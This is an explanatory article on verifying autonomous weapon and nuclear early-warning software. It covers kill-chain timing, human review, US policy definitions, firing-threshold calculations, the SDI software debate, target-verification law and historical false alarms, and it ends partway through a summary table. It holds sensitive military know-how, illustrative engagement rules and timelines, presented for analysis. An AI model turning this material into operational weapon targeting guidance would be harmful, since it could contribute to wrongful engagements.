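# Verifying software that fires weapons on warning signals with little human review

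## What these systems do and what verifying them means

Some weapon systems let software turn a sensor reading into a decision to fire, or into a recommendation that a person has seconds or minutes to check. Navies use such software to shoot down missiles aimed at their ships, and armies use it to defend cities and bases. Nuclear-armed states use related software to warn of an attack while they can still launch their own missiles. Before any of these systems enters service, someone has to judge whether it will fire when it should, and only then. Verification, which means showing that a system meets its written requirements, is a large part of that judgement, and it gets harder as people have less chance to check the running system.

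A warning signal is sensor output that the system treats as evidence of an attack or a threat. An engagement is the use of a weapon against one selected target. Software can perform all of the steps between a warning signal and an engagement.

### From radar echo to gunfire

A warship with a radar antenna 20 metres above the water can't detect an anti-ship missile flying 5 metres above the water until it is about 4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it. The missile then reaches the ship in 92 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 31 seconds at 900 metres a second.

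The table shows both missiles at each stage of the chain, using round figures chosen for illustration. In this example, the radar sweeps the horizon every two seconds and first detects the missile at 20 kilometres. Classification takes ten seconds, and the ship's last defence is a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres.

| Step | What the software decides | Time left, slow missile | Time left, fast missile |
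|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor return | Nothing yet: an echo reaches the receiver | 92 s | 31 s |
| Detection | Whether the echo stands out from noise | 67 s | 22 s |
| Track | Whether successive echoes come from one moving object | 63 s | 18 s |
| Classification | What the object is | 53 s | 8 s |
| Decision rule | Whether this object, on this course, meets the conditions for firing | 53 s | 8 s |
| Human check, if there is one | Nothing | from 53 s to 5 s | from 8 s to under 2 s |
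| Weapon release | When to open fire and where to aim | 5 s | under 2 s |

The radar registers a detection when a signal exceeds a threshold. Waves, rain and birds return echoes, and the radar's own electronics produce signals that resemble them. A low threshold finds the missile sooner but lets more of this noise through. Suppose the radar watches 100,000 patches of sky and sweeps them all every two seconds. If noise crosses the threshold in one patch in a thousand on each sweep, the radar makes 100 false detections every two seconds.

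Tracking removes nearly all false detections caused by noise. If the software opens a track only after three detections in five sweeps, the probability that noise alone produces this pattern in a given patch is about 6p³ per sweep (a detection now, plus any two of the four sweeps before it), where p is the probability of a false detection in that patch in one sweep. With p at one in a thousand, this gives roughly one false track an hour over the whole sky. This estimate assumes that noise is independent from one sweep to the next. But a flock of birds or a decoy is still there two seconds later, so it easily passes the test.

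The classifier then uses whatever the track provides: the object's speed, height and course, and whether it answers a coded radio query that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer. The classifier may follow written rules or be trained on data, in which case it is a learned component. The decision rule compares the classifier's result with conditions that people set in advance. A simple rule might be to fire at anything faster than 200 metres a second that will pass within 500 metres of the ship and has not answered the query. A computer applies such a rule in milliseconds.

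A human reviewer has the time between the decision rule triggering and the last useful moment to fire. In this example, that is about 48 seconds for the slow missile and 6 for the fast one. If eight slow missiles arrive together, the reviewer has 6 seconds for each.

### Four systems on the chain

A ship's crew switch a close-in gun such as the American Phalanx to automatic mode when they expect an attack. The gun then searches for, tracks, evaluates and fires on targets without human approval, and the crew intervene only to stop it if they see something wrong. Its short range limits what it can hit by mistake, but also means that each engagement is over within seconds.

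An area air-defence missile system, such as the American Patriot, covers tens of kilometres of sky that friendly aircraft and airliners may also be using, so classifying targets correctly matters far more. The crew has almost seven minutes to respond to an aircraft approaching at 250 metres a second from 100 kilometres away, but may have only one or two for a short-range ballistic missile. Crews can set Patriot to launch only when they authorise it, or to launch unless they intervene.

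A targeting aid stops earlier in the chain. It merges satellite images, radar, intercepted messages and other feeds, proposes targets, and waits for someone to approve them. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, class such software as decision support and treat it separately from weapons. One of their examples is Palantir's MetaConstellation, which the company says can automatically alert an operator when incoming data satisfy a rule the operator has set. The time pressure usually comes from moving targets and the number of recommendations awaiting approval, rather than from a missile in flight.

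Nuclear early warning has the longest chain from sensor to weapon. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, ground radars later detect the warheads, and software estimates how many missiles there are, where they came from and where they will land. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in 10 or 15. A state that keeps the option of launch on warning, which means launching its own weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands, must assess the warning, decide and launch within that time. In the United States the president decides, and may have only a few minutes to do so. A person therefore approves the launch, but may know about the attack only through sensors and software that could be wrong.

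### Approval, veto, or neither

The quickest way to tell the degrees of human involvement apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. The weapon does not fire if a person must approve each shot, but it does if the person can only veto. This test does not apply to systems that involve no person after activation.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the common names for these arrangements: human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The names describe a mode of operation more than a machine, since a Patriot crew can switch from the first to the second by changing a setting. They also don't indicate how long a person has to veto an action, so a system that allows 48 seconds gets the same label as one that allows 6.

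### The US definitions and the dispute of 2026

The official American vocabulary comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It has three classes:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system belongs to that class too, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
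- A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

Under the third definition, a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group but a model of aircraft does not, so an operator who tells a weapon to attack any bomber of a given type has not selected a target. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target.

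Under these definitions, the ship gun in automatic mode is operator-supervised and therefore autonomous. When such a gun defends a crewed ship against objects rather than people, the directive exempts it from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. Patriot's class depends on its mode. The targeting aid and the nuclear warning network fit these classes poorly because the directive covers only weapon systems, and neither carries a weapon.

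The Department of Defense directive does not require a person in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing this nonexistent requirement. The directive does require a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and how to use the weapon, without controlling each shot.

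In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. It is unclear whether the update has appeared. There are two opposing views on what it should contain.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the definition covers too little. According to the paper, people still apply the definition to the drone or the missile, while the choice of target is moving into the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns weapons. CSIS would name that software in the definition. The paper's main American example is the Maven Smart System, targeting software that the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026.

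CSIS's proposal is inconsistent about targeting aids that wait for human approval. Its definition still requires a system to engage targets without further human intervention, which excludes these aids. But CSIS also wants the directive to cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to destruction, which would include them.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think the directive's definition is too broad. Its wording covers missile interceptors, landmines and, read literally, combat dogs. (The directive excludes mines from its scope, so the objection about landmines applies more to the definition than to the policy.) Lundgren and Wood would keep a similar core definition, limit it to machines, and add terms for each purpose.

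One of Lundgren and Wood's repairs to the definition, the added condition "if properly functioning", matters to anyone who verifies weapons. Without it, a system that "can" select and engage targets would, on a strict reading, stop meeting the definition when it broke down, and the rules would no longer cover it when they were most needed.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, asks for an update instead.

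US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would offset the risk if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced human judgement. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, covers a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If monitoring means that an action goes ahead unless someone objects, the human role would change from approving actions to vetoing them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a planned future.

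### Four kinds of checking

The Department of Defense requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing, but its directive does not define either term. A requirement that a ship's gun must not fire at anything slower than 200 metres a second is enough to show the difference between them.

Verifying the software means checking that the gun follows its firing rules. An engineer might inspect the code, or prove that no input below a set threshold, such as 200, can lead to a command to fire.

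Validation means checking whether the requirement, and the gun built to it, suit the real task. This requirement does not, because it allows the gun to fire on a friendly fighter returning to the ship at 250 metres a second and prevents it from firing on an attack drone flying at 50 metres a second. A gun that passed verification could therefore still shoot down the fighter.

Test and evaluation means running the system, in simulation, in trials or in the field, and judging the results. A navy could fly target drones past the ship at 180 and 220 metres a second, in calm weather and in rain, and record what the gun does. Such trials can expose faults that are not visible in the code. For example, a radar that measures only closing speed will underestimate the speed of a fast object crossing at an angle. Evaluators can use the results for verification, to check whether the gun met the requirement,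 and for validation, to check whether it defended the ship.

Compliance verification checks whether a state is keeping an agreement, which does not depend on whether its software works correctly. Suppose two states agree not to run such guns in automatic mode near civil air routes. Each state's inspectors would need to know where the other's guns are and how their crews set them, but they might never see the code.

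Verification results hold only for stated operating conditions, meaning the range of places, targets, weather, traffic and enemy behaviour for which someone has approved the system. The White House defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as continuing to perform in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended ones. A gun tested only in calm seas may be reliable in those conditions but not robust.

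### The errors, and who is left to catch them

For any one object, or supposed object, the system can be right or wrong in two ways.

| | The system reports a threat | The system reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A real threat is there** | Correct warning | Miss |
| **No threat is there** | False alarm | Correct silence |

A miss also includes recognising a threat and then failing to act on it. A false alarm becomes a wrong engagement when the weapon fires at a real object that it should not have fired at, such as an airliner or a friendly aircraft. A gun that fires at a ghost track, which has no real object behind it, wastes ammunition. A nuclear response to a ghost track, however, would hit the territory of the supposed attacker.

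The Department of Defense uses a similar term, "unintended engagement", for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. That term does not clearly cover an operator who approves a shot at an airliner, believing it to be a bomber, because in one sense the operator did intend to hit that object. "Wrong engagement" covers this case regardless of what the operator intended.

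Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A weapon that never fires makes no wrong engagements but misses every target it should engage, so the directive calls for an acceptable level of risk that still lets the mission succeed.

If the software wrongly decides to fire in a fraction e of the cases where it should hold fire, and a human reviewer stops a share c of those decisions, the rate of wrong engagements is e × (1 − c). If the highest acceptable rate is one in a million and the reviewer catches nine errors in ten, the software's own error rate can be as high as one in 100,000. Without a reviewer, or with one who has so little time that c falls to nearly zero, the software itself must meet the one-in-a-million limit.

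The same can happen when a person still reviews the software's output. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary of the evidence may share its mistake. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats safeguards that were supposed to be separate. The formula stays the same, but c must be the share of errors this reviewer stops in the time the chain allows, and the verifier must rule out beforehand any error that nobody will be able to catch.

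## Stating when the system should fire

Verifying that a weapon fires when it should requires a written statement of when it should fire. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the National Research Council asks developers to state the properties a system will have, the assumptions about its surroundings that those properties depend on, and the level of dependability they claim, preferably as a number. The assumptions matter as much as the code. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable, but when engineers reused it on Ariane 5, its assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the rocket failed catastrophically.

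According to the National Research Council, software fails far more often because nobody specified what it should do in some circumstance, or because someone specified the wrong behaviour, than because of simple coding errors. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, goes further and says that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

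### From the world to the signal

A navy can say in one sentence that a ship's gun should shoot down whatever is attacking the ship and nothing else, but no sensor measures whether an object is attacking. A radar measures the object's speed, its heading and some information about its shape. Whether the object is hostile depends on who sent it and why, and whether the crew may lawfully shoot at it depends on what it is and how people are using it.

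Engineers may prefer to write the requirement about the signals, because they can test those, but software can then meet the requirement and still do the wrong thing. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) gives the example of an Airbus A320 with an interlock to stop the pilot from engaging reverse thrust in the air. Its designers had worked from a requirement to disable reverse thrust unless the software was receiving pulses from the turning wheels. When the aircraft landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993, the tyres slid on the water and the wheels didn't turn. The software disabled reverse thrust, as required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Jackson argues that if the requirement had been about whether the aircraft was on the ground, someone might have questioned whether wheel pulses were a good enough sign of that.

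For the gun, this means keeping the requirement about the world, the rule about signals, and the assumption that connects them:

- Requirement: the gun does not fire at friendly aircraft.
- Rule for the software: do not fire at an object that has answered the coded radio query.
- Assumption: every friendly aircraft near the ship answers the query.

If the software obeys the rule and the assumption is true, the gun meets the requirement. Checking the code can establish only that the software obeys the rule, so someone has to look at the aircraft to check the assumption.

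### Three ways to break a requirement

A gun that ignores everything slower than 200 metres a second lets attack drones through, so this sample requirement sets a lower limit:

> In automatic mode, the gun shall fire at an object if and only if the object is airborne, is flying faster than 40 metres a second, is on a course that will take it within 500 metres of the ship, and has not answered the coded query.

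Suppose a friendly fighter returns from combat with its radio equipment destroyed. It is heading for the aircraft carrier beside the ship at 250 metres a second and can't answer the query, so under the requirement the gun must fire. The navy could amend the requirement so that the gun holds fire in a return corridor. This assumes that a damaged aircraft can still steer into the corridor and that the enemy doesn't know where the corridor is. A missile that happens to fly down the corridor will reach the ship unopposed.

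Now suppose the ship is lying near a coastal airport. A storm forces an airliner off its usual approach, and it passes over the ship at 80 metres a second, 300 metres up. Airliners don't carry the equipment to answer a military query, so under the requirement the gun must again fire. Air defences have shot down real airliners. A no-fire zone along the usual approach wouldn't help, because this airliner has left it. The gun could instead hold fire on anything that transmits a civil identification code, as airliners do, but that rule is reliable only if every airliner's transmitter is working and no enemy has put one on a drone.

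In the third case, the enemy sends ten cheap decoys that fly like missiles, followed by one real missile. The gun fires at all ten decoys and may have no ammunition left for the missile. To prevent this, the navy could require an object's radar echo and heat to match recordings of known missiles before the gun fires. This rule fails if the enemy has a decoy that matches the recordings or a new missile that doesn't.

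The requirement now has six conditions instead of three, and its operating conditions include several claims about pilots, transmitters and enemy engineers that inspecting the code can't confirm. Each fix also adds a way for a real missile to get past the gun. Better wording can't remove this trade-off, so someone has to decide how many missed missiles to accept to avoid one wrong engagement.

### The firing threshold

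Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that an object is a real threat. Let F be the loss from a wrong engagement and M the loss from a miss, in the same units, and assume the two correct outcomes have zero loss.

- If the weapon fires, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- If it holds fire, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M.

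Firing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Rearranged, the rule is to fire only when

p > F / (F + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, F = M and the threshold is 0.5, so the weapon should fire whenever a threat is more likely than not. If a wrong engagement is 99 times as bad as a miss, F = 99M and the threshold is 0.99. Among 100 objects that each have a 0.99 probability of being a threat, on average one is not a threat. Firing at all of them results in one wrong engagement on average, which is as bad as the 99 misses that result from holding fire.

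The gun's accuracy doesn't change the threshold as long as it is equally likely to hit a missile and an airliner, because the chance of a hit then cancels out of the formula. Time does matter, because the formula compares firing now with never firing, while a crew with 40 seconds left loses little by waiting for more radar sweeps. The comparison should therefore be made at the last useful moment to fire, or earlier if the gun has other targets to engage.

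The probability p also depends on how common missiles are where the ship is operating. Suppose a track's features are 1,000 times as likely to come from a missile as from anything else. In a battle in which one track in ten is a missile, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1,000 to 9, and p is about 0.99. In a peaceful strait where one track in 100,000 is a missile, the same features give a p of about 0.01. A gun that the navy set up for the battle would badly overestimate p in the strait, so the same software and threshold could make it fire at harmless tracks. The operating conditions therefore have to include the share of tracks that the designers assumed would be real threats.

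Engineers can calculate the threshold from F and M, but setting those two values requires judgements about lives, ships and political consequences. The government that fields the weapon and the commanders it authorises should choose them. If a wrong engagement would kill 150 passengers, a miss would kill 50 sailors and every death counts equally, F is 3M and the threshold is 0.75. A government might reasonably give the passengers more weight, because they are civilians and bystanders. For launch on warning, F is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, while M is only what a state would lose by waiting for the first warheads to land before it responds. That loss is smaller if its submarines could still retaliate.

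Any threshold t implies that F/M is t/(1 − t), even if the government never discusses F or M. A technician who sets the threshold at 0.9 has therefore decided that one wrong engagement is as bad as nine misses.

### The missile-defence software dispute of the 1980s

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for the means to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) that followed planned a network of sensors and weapons in space and on the ground. Its software would have to track thousands of Soviet warheads, distinguish them from decoys and assign weapons to them. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, sat on the panel advising the programme on this software. He resigned in June 1985 and sent eight essays with his resignation letter.

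Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, bases the main argument on six features of the planned system:

1. **Unknown targets.** Programmers choose recognition methods and noise filters to suit the enemy's weapons. They could not know how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave, and the enemy could change some of them on the day of battle.
2. **Damage during use.** Software had coped with broken components only where the failures were predictable, rare and independent, and where there was spare capacity and no hard deadline. An attack on the network would remove all of these advantages.
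3. **No realistic test.** Even minor changes to aircraft software go through ground tests and flight tests, and faults still appear in combat. Nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack.
4. **No repairs during use.** Programmers used to fly out to navy ships by helicopter to correct software in the field, and Parnas thought that software became reliable only through such corrections. A nuclear war would be over too soon.
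5. **Hard deadlines under an unknown load.** To guarantee that a program finishes on time, its designers must know the heaviest load it will face. Here the load would depend on the enemy.
6. **Size and constant change.** The software would be the largest ever attempted. It would join many sensors and weapons, each with complex software of its own that its makers could alter independently.

Parnas concludes from these premises that Americans would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He is claiming that nobody would have had good grounds for relying on the system beforehand, even if it would have worked when needed.

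Parnas had two objections to relying on mathematical proof where tests fell short. The first was that he had seen proofs only of programs well under 500 lines long, though proofs now cover much longer programs. The second applies to programs of any length. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but nobody knew enough about the attack to write a specification worth trusting.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) generalizes this objection. He starts with a program that should split a number C into two factors. The specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14 and expects 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1 in the specification. Smith would therefore say that such a proof is evidence of "relative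 consistency" between two descriptions, the specification and the program, and drop the word "correctness".

A more careful specification would fix the factoring program, but the deeper difficulty is that people base both the program and the specification on a model, a simplified picture of the world, and a proof does not compare the model with the world. Smith's example is the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which in October 1960 reported a mass of Soviet missiles when its signals bounced off the rising moon. The designers' model did not include the moon, and neither would a specification based on it, so a proof would probably have missed the fault. A simulation would probably have missed it too, since its builders also work from a model.

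This argument applies to every program that acts on the world, including those that help land airliners, so it can't by itself show that missile defence was hopeless. Smith accepts that people come to rely on software by using it in its real setting for a long time and surviving its failures. SDI could not have had such a period of use, so Parnas's case depends most on the lack of a realistic test. Smith does not think a human decision-maker solves the problem either, because a person with the same few seconds also reasons from a partial model. He therefore suggests negotiating treaties that slow the weapons down.

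### The defenders' reply and the verdict of 1988

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, published *Summer Study 1985* in December 1985. It concluded that technology that could be developed within several years would be good enough for the software. However, the group conceded much of Parnas's case. It agreed that the system could not be tested at full scale short of war, and acknowledged that nobody had yet devised the military's operational requirements for it. It also criticised the designs it had seen from contractors, who had chosen the sensors and weapons first and left the software to be added later.

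The Eastport Study Group's answer was to replace one tightly coordinated network with loosely connected battle groups that could act largely on their own. It estimated that tight coordination, for example to stop two weapons from shooting at the same missile, improved performance by only about 20 percent in some cases and caused many of the difficulties in testing. Without it, testers could test small parts and infer how the whole would perform. The group pointed out that the United States already trusted its own nuclear missiles on this basis. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners expect about 80 percent to do so in war, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's.

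The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also argued that decentralising the system would break the programming into smaller, more manageable problems. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft by the computer scientist John McCarthy, argued instead that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that there was no trustworthy specification to verify the programs against.

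Loose coordination deals well with the problems of size and damage, but much less well with unknown targets. If 100 battle groups each have an independent 80 percent chance of working, about 80 will work, give or take four. But if all 100 use the same method to tell warheads from decoys, a decoy that defeats one group can defeat them all. This is a common-cause failure, and testing the groups one at a time against some other decoy would not reveal it.

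Congress asked its research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to judge the matter. Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had put together the Eastport report, sat on the advisory panel. The agency's *SDI* (1988) calls dependable software for advanced missile defence a "formidable challenge" because it is hard to test realistically. The Los Angeles Times, in *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, relayed a Washington Post story that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it had to stop a Soviet attack. A June item in the same newspaper, *The World* (1988), said only that the software might fail the first and only time it was used. In both versions, the agency was closer to Parnas than to his former panel on testing. The United States never built the full system, so the prediction was never tested.

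### How much of the argument applies to a ship's gun

A gun with its own radar is a much easier case than a continental missile shield, and most of the premises are only partly true.

| Premise about SDI | Does it hold for a ship's gun? |
|---|---|
| Unknown targets | Partly. A navy can study missiles it has captured, bought or observed, but not a new missile or decoy. |
| Damage during use | Mostly not. The gun doesn't depend on a large network, unless the navy connects it to one. |
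| No realistic test | Mostly not. Crews can fire at target drones and missiles, though not at a real enemy or among real airliners. |
| No repairs during use | Only within an engagement. Engineers can correct the software before the next one. |
| Hard deadlines, unknown load | Partly. The deadlines are hard, but designers can state how many targets the gun can handle. A larger attack may still come. |
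| Size and constant change | No, as long as the gun remains a separate system. |
| No trustworthy specification | Partly. Engineers can specify speeds and courses, but not hostility. |

Experience also makes it easier to state when the gun should fire. Parnas observed that engineers find requirements easy to settle in advance only after building a similar system. Sari (2026) reports in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the American Phalanx gun has been in service since 1980 and that more than twenty other countries have adopted it. But navies have gained that experience mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians, so it supports confidence only in those conditions. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about what the enemy will send and who else is in the sky, so a verifier of such a gun should spend more effort on those questions than on the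 code.

### The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari notes that the rule is also customary international law. The duty applies to the specific target of each attack, so a navy can't satisfy it just by verifying the gun's software.

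Sari divides the duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding what the target is in law, and establishing which individual person or object the weapon will attack. Engineers can turn three of these into requirements that they can test:

- Gathering information: the software shall send the coded query three times and listen for a civil identification code before it fires.
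- Assessing reliability: the software shall hold fire if the radar has failed its self-test, or if two sensors disagree about the object's height.
- Establishing the individual target: if two tracks cross, the software shall repeat its checks before firing at either.

Even these cover only the sources of information and the sensor faults that the engineers thought of.

Specifying which objects are legally military objectives is harder. Lawyers can settle this in advance for an anti-ship missile in flight, because such a missile is a military objective by its nature. The software then only has to recognise one. Some objects, such as a civilian boat carrying ammunition, become military objectives only through how people use them. Radar can't detect that use, and a list of shapes and speeds would not capture it.

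The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that operators must meet the duty in full before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that this is impossible, because the duty applies to the actual object under attack, and nobody knows at activation which object that will be. When a crew switches its gun to automatic mode, the missile it will shoot at may still be on its launcher. Proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, raises the same problem, because nobody can finish assessing it until they have verified the target. If Sari is right, some checking has to happen after activation, and in a gun that fires without human approval, only the software can do it. The Red Cross also holds that machines may never make legal assessments, which would limit the software to factual checks against a category that people had already judged lawful.

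The word "feasible" is the part that least resembles a software requirement, because what is feasible depends on the circumstances. Checks that are feasible against a slow missile that leaves 48 seconds may not be feasible against a fast one that leaves six. Engineers can approximate the word with a schedule of the checks the software must complete for each amount of time remaining. The firing threshold can't replace this schedule. A gun could calculate a probability of 0.995, pass a threshold of 0.99 and fire with 40 seconds left, without sending a second query that would have identified a friendly aircraft. Its users would then have left a feasible check undone.

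## False alarms in nuclear warning systems and the error rate they imply

Launching nuclear weapons by mistake would do so much harm that launch on warning requires near certainty that an attack is real. Whether a warning can ever provide that certainty depends on how often the system raises false alarms. Much of the public evidence comes from four false alarms between 1960 and 1983. Official American records cover three of them, while the account of the fourth, a Soviet alarm, comes mostly from the officer on duty.

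### The moon over Thule, October 1960

The US Air Force asked for a chain of missile-warning radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the radars had to work in all weather, aim at 100 per cent reliability, and reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, though Ray's summary doesn't mention false alarms from the moon.

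The design used two kinds of radar. Scanning radars, each with a fixed antenna 400 feet wide, swept two thin fans of sky just above the horizon, out to about 4,600 kilometres. A steerable tracking radar was meant to follow whatever crossed the fans, partly to reduce false alarms. But the Pentagon had capped the budget, and the first site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960 with four scanning radars and no tracker. Builders finished the tracker in July 1961.

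On 5 October the radar detected echoes from the moon. An echo from the edge of the radar's range returns in about 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. If a radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, its software can match the late echo to a recent pulse and place the moon a few thousand kilometres away, where a missile might be.

Accounts differ on what happened next. According to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), the system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. By contrast, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues report in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that the system predicted no impact points. They add that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the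 alarm as false. Their study was top secret when they wrote it, so they had little reason to play the incident down for the public. According to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, a secondary account, officers took 15 to 20 minutes to show that the warning was false.

The lack of impact points was a good reason to doubt the warning, since a missile's path ends on the ground and the moon's doesn't. Engineers later improved the filter that removes unwanted echoes. A month's trial in which nobody relied on the output would probably have found the fault earlier. At Thule's latitude the moon is above the horizon for about two weeks of each month, so it would have passed through the radar fans.

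### Exercise data on live screens, November 1979

By 1979 NORAD was using a computer system called 427M to merge data from satellites and radars and send the results to other command posts. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Engineers tested new software on the same system NORAD was using to watch for missiles.

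On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, though the president was not on board. The alert lasted six minutes.

In NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, output from test software simulating an attack somehow crossed into the live display, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records. Newspapers had mistakenly reported that someone loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of work had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

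The officers on duty contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so people doubted the warning from the start. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the outset they had thought the warning was very probably false.

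Nobody had tried to push simulated data onto the live screens to check that it would be blocked. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials turned the request down for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test site for $16 million. GAO expected the site to prevent a repeat. This is plausible even though nobody found the exact fault, because physical separation blocks any route between the test and live systems.

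### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check its lines to them. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a chip in the machine that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some zeros with twos.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reconstructed the false alert of 3 June 1980 for the Senate. At 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched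 missiles.

The officers said they rejected the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Borning puts the time to cancellation at three minutes and 12 seconds. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew were still following the procedure the alert had started.

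Engineers then ran the system in the same configuration, hoping to make the fault recur. It recurred on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Ford Aerospace concluded that the chip had caused the fault. But in July the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that the suspect circuit had not failed again in tests.

NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so nobody there could have noticed an error in an outgoing message. A test engineer could have found this weakness by deliberately changing digits in a message and waiting to see whether anyone noticed. Borning notes that the messages also lacked the usual error-detecting codes. The sender computes such a code, a number, from the contents of a message, and the receiver recomputes it and compares the two. This catches damage that happens after the sender computes the code. If the chip alters the message before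 then, the code will match the altered message.

NORAD therefore added an error-detecting code and a program that compared outgoing messages with the original data. It also gave its officers a display of outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for line checks. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

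Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data, because the command posts had been confused for a while after deciding that the data were wrong. Officers who have just learned to distrust the data on their screens may miss a real attack.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Borning tried to find out whether Soviet systems had failed in similar ways, but couldn't. The most famous Soviet case had happened more than three years before he wrote, and it became public only in the 1990s.

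Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning satellite system Oko reported the launch of an American land-based missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. In later interviews he said that an American attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. The usual explanation is that the software mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds, in line with the satellite's view of the missile fields, for rocket exhaust.

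The Soviet Union published no investigation, so accounts of the timing and the conversations in the bunker rely largely on Petrov's memory. He recalled deciding within minutes, before the radars could have shown whether missiles were coming. If sunlight did cause the false alarm, a year of observing the American missile fields, with nobody relying on the warnings, could have shown how the satellites responded to low sun in each season.

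| Alarm | What failed | What stopped it | Time taken | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Software took the moon's echo for missiles | No predicted impact points | 15 to 20 minutes, in one account | A month's trial with nobody relying on the output |
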